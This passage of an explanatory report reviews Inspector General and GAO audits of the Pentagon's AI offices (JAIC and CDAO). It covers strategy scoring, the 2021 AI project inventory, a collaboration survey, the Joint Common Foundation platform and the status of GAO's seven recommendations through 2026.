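The audit contained 34 recommendations, counting each one separately for every official who received it. At publication, eight were unresolved, 23 were resolved and three were closed. Five of the eight unresolved recommendations were addressed to the Navy, which had disputed a finding on physical security without responding to the recommendations. Two were addressed to the JAIC, and the Strategic Capabilities Office had rejected the eighth as unnecessary. The three closed recommendations all dealt with security, so none of the seven addressed to the JAIC was complete yet.

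Most of the recommendations have since closed. Public records list three as open, all of them for the services to correct security weaknesses in login controls, monitoring for unusual activity, and the protection of data centers, server racks and keys. None of the seven recommendations to the JAIC is listed as open.

The Inspector General's office evaluated DoD's central AI office again after the CDAO replaced the JAIC. It chose to do this evaluation itself, as part of a series on DoD's use of AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024). The evaluators examined how well the CDAO developed AI strategy and policy, and how it acquired and developed AI products and services. They issued their report, DODIG-2025-039, on 14 November 2024.

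DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024) mainly found that the CDAO was overdue with both DoD's AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI adoption strategy, and that the delays affected the office's own roles and responsibilities. The report made two recommendations to the CDAO and listed one as closed and the other as resolved on publication. According to Federal News Network, the office had handed over the implementation plan shortly before the report came out. DoD later issued the policy as a directive that set out the CDAO's responsibilities.

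JAIC officials had blamed their delay on a lack of formal authority. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary from the start, but it still fell behind on the same kind of document. The two cases are not directly comparable, because the CDAO was responsible for data and analytics as well as AI. Even so, the CDAO's delay makes it less likely that the late designation was the main cause of the JAIC's delay.

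## GAO's document reviews and survey of 2022

GAO published two reports on DoD's AI work in early 2022. A report on AI for weapon systems came out on 17 February. The main review, published on 30 March, is the public version of a sensitive report that GAO issued in February. GAO removed details that DoD considered sensitive, mostly about how the JAIC compiled its AI inventory.

In the main review, GAO examined whether DoD's AI strategies and plans were complete, whether DoD knew what AI projects it had, and how well its organizations worked together. GAO mostly applied the general standards of good management it uses for any federal agency, whereas the Inspector General had checked whether officials had carried out particular orders.

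### Scoring the strategies

Seven of the ten characteristics on GAO's checklist came from its earlier work on what a comprehensive strategy should contain. The other three, on ethics, workforce and risk, came from federal standards for internal control. Two analysts marked each document as covering each characteristic fully, partly or not at all. A third analyst settled the results without knowing who the first two were, and all three discussed any differences until they agreed.

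GAO gave DoD's 2018 AI strategy four full marks and six partial ones. The strategy got a partial mark for risk because it lists risks of AI but does not explain how DoD would reduce or respond to them. It got another partial mark for resources because it discusses them only in general terms. It got a full mark for workforce because it makes the workforce one of its strategic areas.

GAO then scored nine related documents. Four were department-wide plans on AI governance, digital modernization, data, and AI education. The Army, Air Force, and Marine Corps had each written one, and the Navy had written two.

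| Characteristic | Fully covered | Partly covered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Commitment to a skilled workforce | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Statement of the mission | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Who does what, and how they coordinate | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Commitment to ethics | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| The problem, the scope and the method used | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Planned steps, milestones and measures of progress | 1 | 8 | 0 |
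| Money and other resources | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Risks and responses to them | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Outside events that could affect the goals | 0 | 3 | 6 |

GAO published no overall total, but its table adds up to 41 full marks, 30 partial marks and 19 gaps, out of 90. All nine documents stated goals, but none fully covered the resources needed to reach them, the outside events that might interfere, or the risks.

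The criteria explain part of this pattern. For ethics and workforce, managers must demonstrate a commitment, and a document can meet that standard by naming the subject as a priority. For risk, managers must identify, analyze and respond to problems, which is much harder. The eight full marks for workforce therefore do not mean that DoD had eight good plans for hiring AI specialists.

Officials gave GAO several reasons for the gaps. A JAIC official said DoD had not yet determined resources when it issued the 2018 strategy. The Air Force's document had no section on methodology because it followed the structure of that strategy, which had none. The Marine Corps thought its AI work was too immature for milestones and performance measures. A Navy official said the Navy had too few AI systems in use to provide the data needed to determine risk, although a plan can consider what might go wrong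 before a system enters service.

The Army had a better argument. One of its officials said that performance measures normally go in an execute order, the instruction to carry out a plan, rather than in a strategy. If so, GAO could fault the Army's strategy for omitting measures the Army had recorded elsewhere.

GAO attributed the gaps to a lack of guidance. In September 2018 the Deputy Secretary had ordered the military departments to write annexes to the AI strategy, but his memo did not specify what the annexes should contain. A Navy official said the services received no other guidance.

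A checklist like this can show that a plan lacks a budget or a way to measure progress, and anyone with access to the documents can check the marks. But the marks don't measure whether the plan is good or whether anyone followed it. A Navy official told GAO that some actions in the Navy's annex were proposals that nobody carried out, and the annex would have received the same marks if the Navy had completed them all.

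### The April 2021 inventory

In December 2020, Congress expressed concern about a lack of coordination among DoD's many AI programs. It gave the JAIC director 120 days to produce an inventory listing each program's budget line, current and planned funding, industry and university partners, and the organizations due to take over its results.

The JAIC delivered its inventory in April 2021. It identified 685 AI projects in DoD's unclassified budget documents for research and development and for procurement. According to GAO's weapons report, the Army had 232, the Navy 215, the Air Force and Space Force together 80, the Marine Corps 33, and other parts of DoD 125. The JAIC found 88 percent of the projects in research and development budgets.

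The inventory left out classified projects and those funded from DoD's operations and maintenance budget, which covers running costs, because the budget documents for them were not fully machine-readable. JAIC officials expected to find more AI projects in these categories but could not estimate how many. They also could not tell Congress how much DoD was spending on AI, because AI is usually part of a larger program and the budget documents do not list its cost separately.

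The JAIC's total of 685 is hard to compare with the Inspector General's earlier count of 446 projects, and the difference does not necessarily mean that DoD's AI work had grown by half. The Inspector General's auditors had asked components about their projects, whereas the JAIC searched budget documents. GAO's March report describes the JAIC's entries as "project and line item accounts" that include AI work, and one account may cover several projects.

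The JAIC told Congress about these limits and planned a second phase, using a new web tool on Advana, DoD's central data-analysis platform. GAO objected mainly to the schedule. In October 2021, the contractors building the tool issued a road map that covered work through December 2021 and gave delivery dates but not how long each task would take. The JAIC expected to keep refining the tool for two to three years, and the official in charge had identified problems that could leave the second inventory incomplete too. GAO wanted a single plan for all the remaining work.

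GAO compared the titles of the AI projects in the inventory with DoD's list of 88 major weapon systems and found clear matches for 17, including the MQ-9 drone. The true number may be higher, because most of the projects were not yet tied to a particular system.

The weapons report also drew on interviews with officials from more than 20 DoD organizations and four companies. GAO found that most AI for combat was still in development, with a few exceptions such as Project Maven. It identified obstacles including slow purchasing, a shortage of skilled staff, a lack of shared computing infrastructure, unlabeled data, and users' reluctance to trust AI.

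Older equipment posed a more practical problem. When an Air Force laboratory wanted to install AI on the U-2 spy plane, the program office initially said the aircraft had no processing space to spare. The laboratory's staff inspected the plane and found one obsolete computing area they could use. GAO made no recommendations in the weapons report because it thought it was too soon to judge the remedies that the JAIC and the services had begun.

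### The collaboration survey

Between June and October 2021, GAO sent questionnaires to 61 people in 39 organizations and received 54 replies. The organizations included the services, the combatant commands, the intelligence agencies and the JAIC itself. GAO tried to reach every organization involved instead of drawing a sample, but it still relied on a few people to describe very large organizations, such as the Army, which received six questionnaires.

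Most collaboration was informal. Ninety-four percent of respondents used informal discussions with at least one partner organization, but written agreements supported only 23 percent of the working relationships they reported. Respondents described 101 relationships with the JAIC and rated the extent of collaboration in 49 percent of them as only "little" or "some", the two lowest ratings on a four-point scale.

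Respondents from 20 organizations thought unclear roles and responsibilities made collaboration harder. The 2018 founding memo had only encouraged components to collaborate with the center. Three years later, GAO found that DoD still had not identified which organizations had to collaborate with it, or fully defined the JAIC's role in the governance structure. The JAIC director co-chaired the steering group, but a senior JAIC official pointed out that the structure did not ensure collaboration with the center.

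A respondent from the Pentagon's intelligence office said the services and agencies often did not participate in the JAIC's subcommittees, which were still getting organized. Respondents from all four intelligence agencies that replied said classification or data-sharing rules were an obstacle.

Only 24 percent of respondents used the definition of AI from the 2018 strategy, while half used the one Congress had written into law in January 2021. GAO may have inflated that second share, because it printed the 2021 definition in the questionnaire, asked whether the organization used it, and let anyone who answered yes skip ahead. Even so, the replies support the Inspector General's finding that DoD had no definition in general use.

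GAO also rated DoD against seven leading practices for collaboration, such as tracking outcomes and sustaining leadership. It gave all seven the middle mark, "partially included". The ratings therefore show little about which problem mattered most, and the survey replies are more informative.

### What became of the Joint Common Foundation

DoD hoped the JAIC's shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, would improve collaboration. The JAIC opened it for unclassified work in March 2021, and by July it had 100 users and seven projects. It seems to have attracted more interest than use, since 12 of the 39 organizations surveyed named it among their most important activities with the JAIC.

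The JAIC had no plans to require anyone to use its tools, and hoped to attract users by making the tools simple and widely available. But the Army had already started its own platform, Coeus, which it intended to link to the JAIC's. The JAIC built its platform partly on cloud services that the Air Force was already running.

The pandemic delayed the work, as did budget and contract problems, including the cancellation of a large cloud-computing contract. By November 2021 the JAIC had no date for full operation and had not finished a road map due that August.

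In January 2023, officials told GAO that they had merged key parts of the Joint Common Foundation into Advana. In September 2025, the CDAO confirmed that DoD had stopped supporting the platform, which DoD had offered the Inspector General as its central repository. The CDAO also confirmed that DoD had developed alternatives, which it said programs and individual users across DoD had adopted.

### Seven recommendations and their status

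DoD agreed to all seven recommendations. By August 2026, GAO had closed six of them as implemented.

| What GAO recommended | DoD's reply in 2022 | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance requiring future AI strategies to cover all ten characteristics | Agreed, and planned to use GAO's own AI accountability framework | Closed after a new strategy in November 2023 |
| 2. Procedures and timelines for reviewing the AI strategy and its annexes | Agreed, but wanted it addressed to the military departments, not the services | Closed after DoD set up an annual review in March 2024 |
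| 3. A full plan for completing the AI inventory | Agreed, with a plan to follow once the CDAO was fully operational | Closed after DoD gave the White House budget office a road map |
| 4. Guidance that defines outcomes and includes performance indicators | Agreed, with a plan to follow | Closed after the 2023 strategy and guidance in 2024 |
| 5. A road map for the Joint Common Foundation | Agreed, with a plan to follow | Closed after a road map and the move to alternatives |
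| 6. A timeline and guidance for common AI terminology | Agreed, and promised a common definition after its next AI strategy | Closed after a memo in September 2023 |
| 7. Guidance and agreements on who is responsible for what | Agreed, with a plan to follow | Open, with completion expected by April 2027 |

The change of office slowed the response. DoD put off planning for four of the recommendations until the CDAO was fully operational, which it expected to happen in June 2022. JAIC officials had also expected to issue an updated AI strategy that summer, but the CDAO instead wrote a single strategy for data, analytics and AI, published in November 2023. Of the actions that GAO credits and dates, only the terminology memo and the first road map for the Joint Common Foundation came before that month. The rest came at least 19 months after GAO's report.

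GAO often closed a recommendation because DoD had produced a suitable document. It closed the first because the 2023 strategy includes the four principles of GAO's accountability framework, which overlap with the ten characteristics. GAO did not publish new scores, so its status page does not show whether the new strategy fully covers resources and risk. GAO also accepted a process for developing and assessing performance indicators.

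The memo had a limited effect on terminology. When GAO followed up on a separate review of the AI workforce, it found that DoD's plans still used inconsistent terms after the memo, including "innovation workforce" and "digital talent".

The inventory is also still hard for outsiders to judge. GAO notes in a review of generative AI that DoD is exempt from the requirement that federal agencies submit inventories of their AI uses. CDAO officials told GAO that DoD had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific situation in which DoD employs AI, so this figure is not comparable with the 685 entries from 2021.

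The open recommendation, on roles and responsibilities, is the closest to the JAIC's original problem. The CDAO received a charter in November 2024, and a second directive was supposed to define what the rest of DoD had to do. The CDAO had not published that directive when DoD moved the office under Research and Engineering in August 2025. The move required officials to update the charter too, and a year later they were still coordinating both documents.

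### GAO's later reviews

In June 2023, GAO reported that DoD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timeline for writing any. It recommended that DoD issue such guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. All four agreed. In updates dated between November 2024 and May 2025, GAO lists the department-wide recommendation as partly addressed and the other three as open. The Navy and the Air Force had said they would act after the CDAO issued its AI strategy.

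GAO's December 2023 workforce review found that DoD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. DoD had not assigned responsibility for the remaining steps or set a timeline for them. By September 2025 DoD had partly addressed one of GAO's three recommendations and completed none. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged federal agencies to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases.

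GAO found similar gaps in October 2026, when it reviewed Responsible AI, DoD's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. It recommended that the CDAO define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum that deals with these issues, and address a staff shortage. As of February 2026, the office overseeing the work had filled three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO also asked Congress to consider directing DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.
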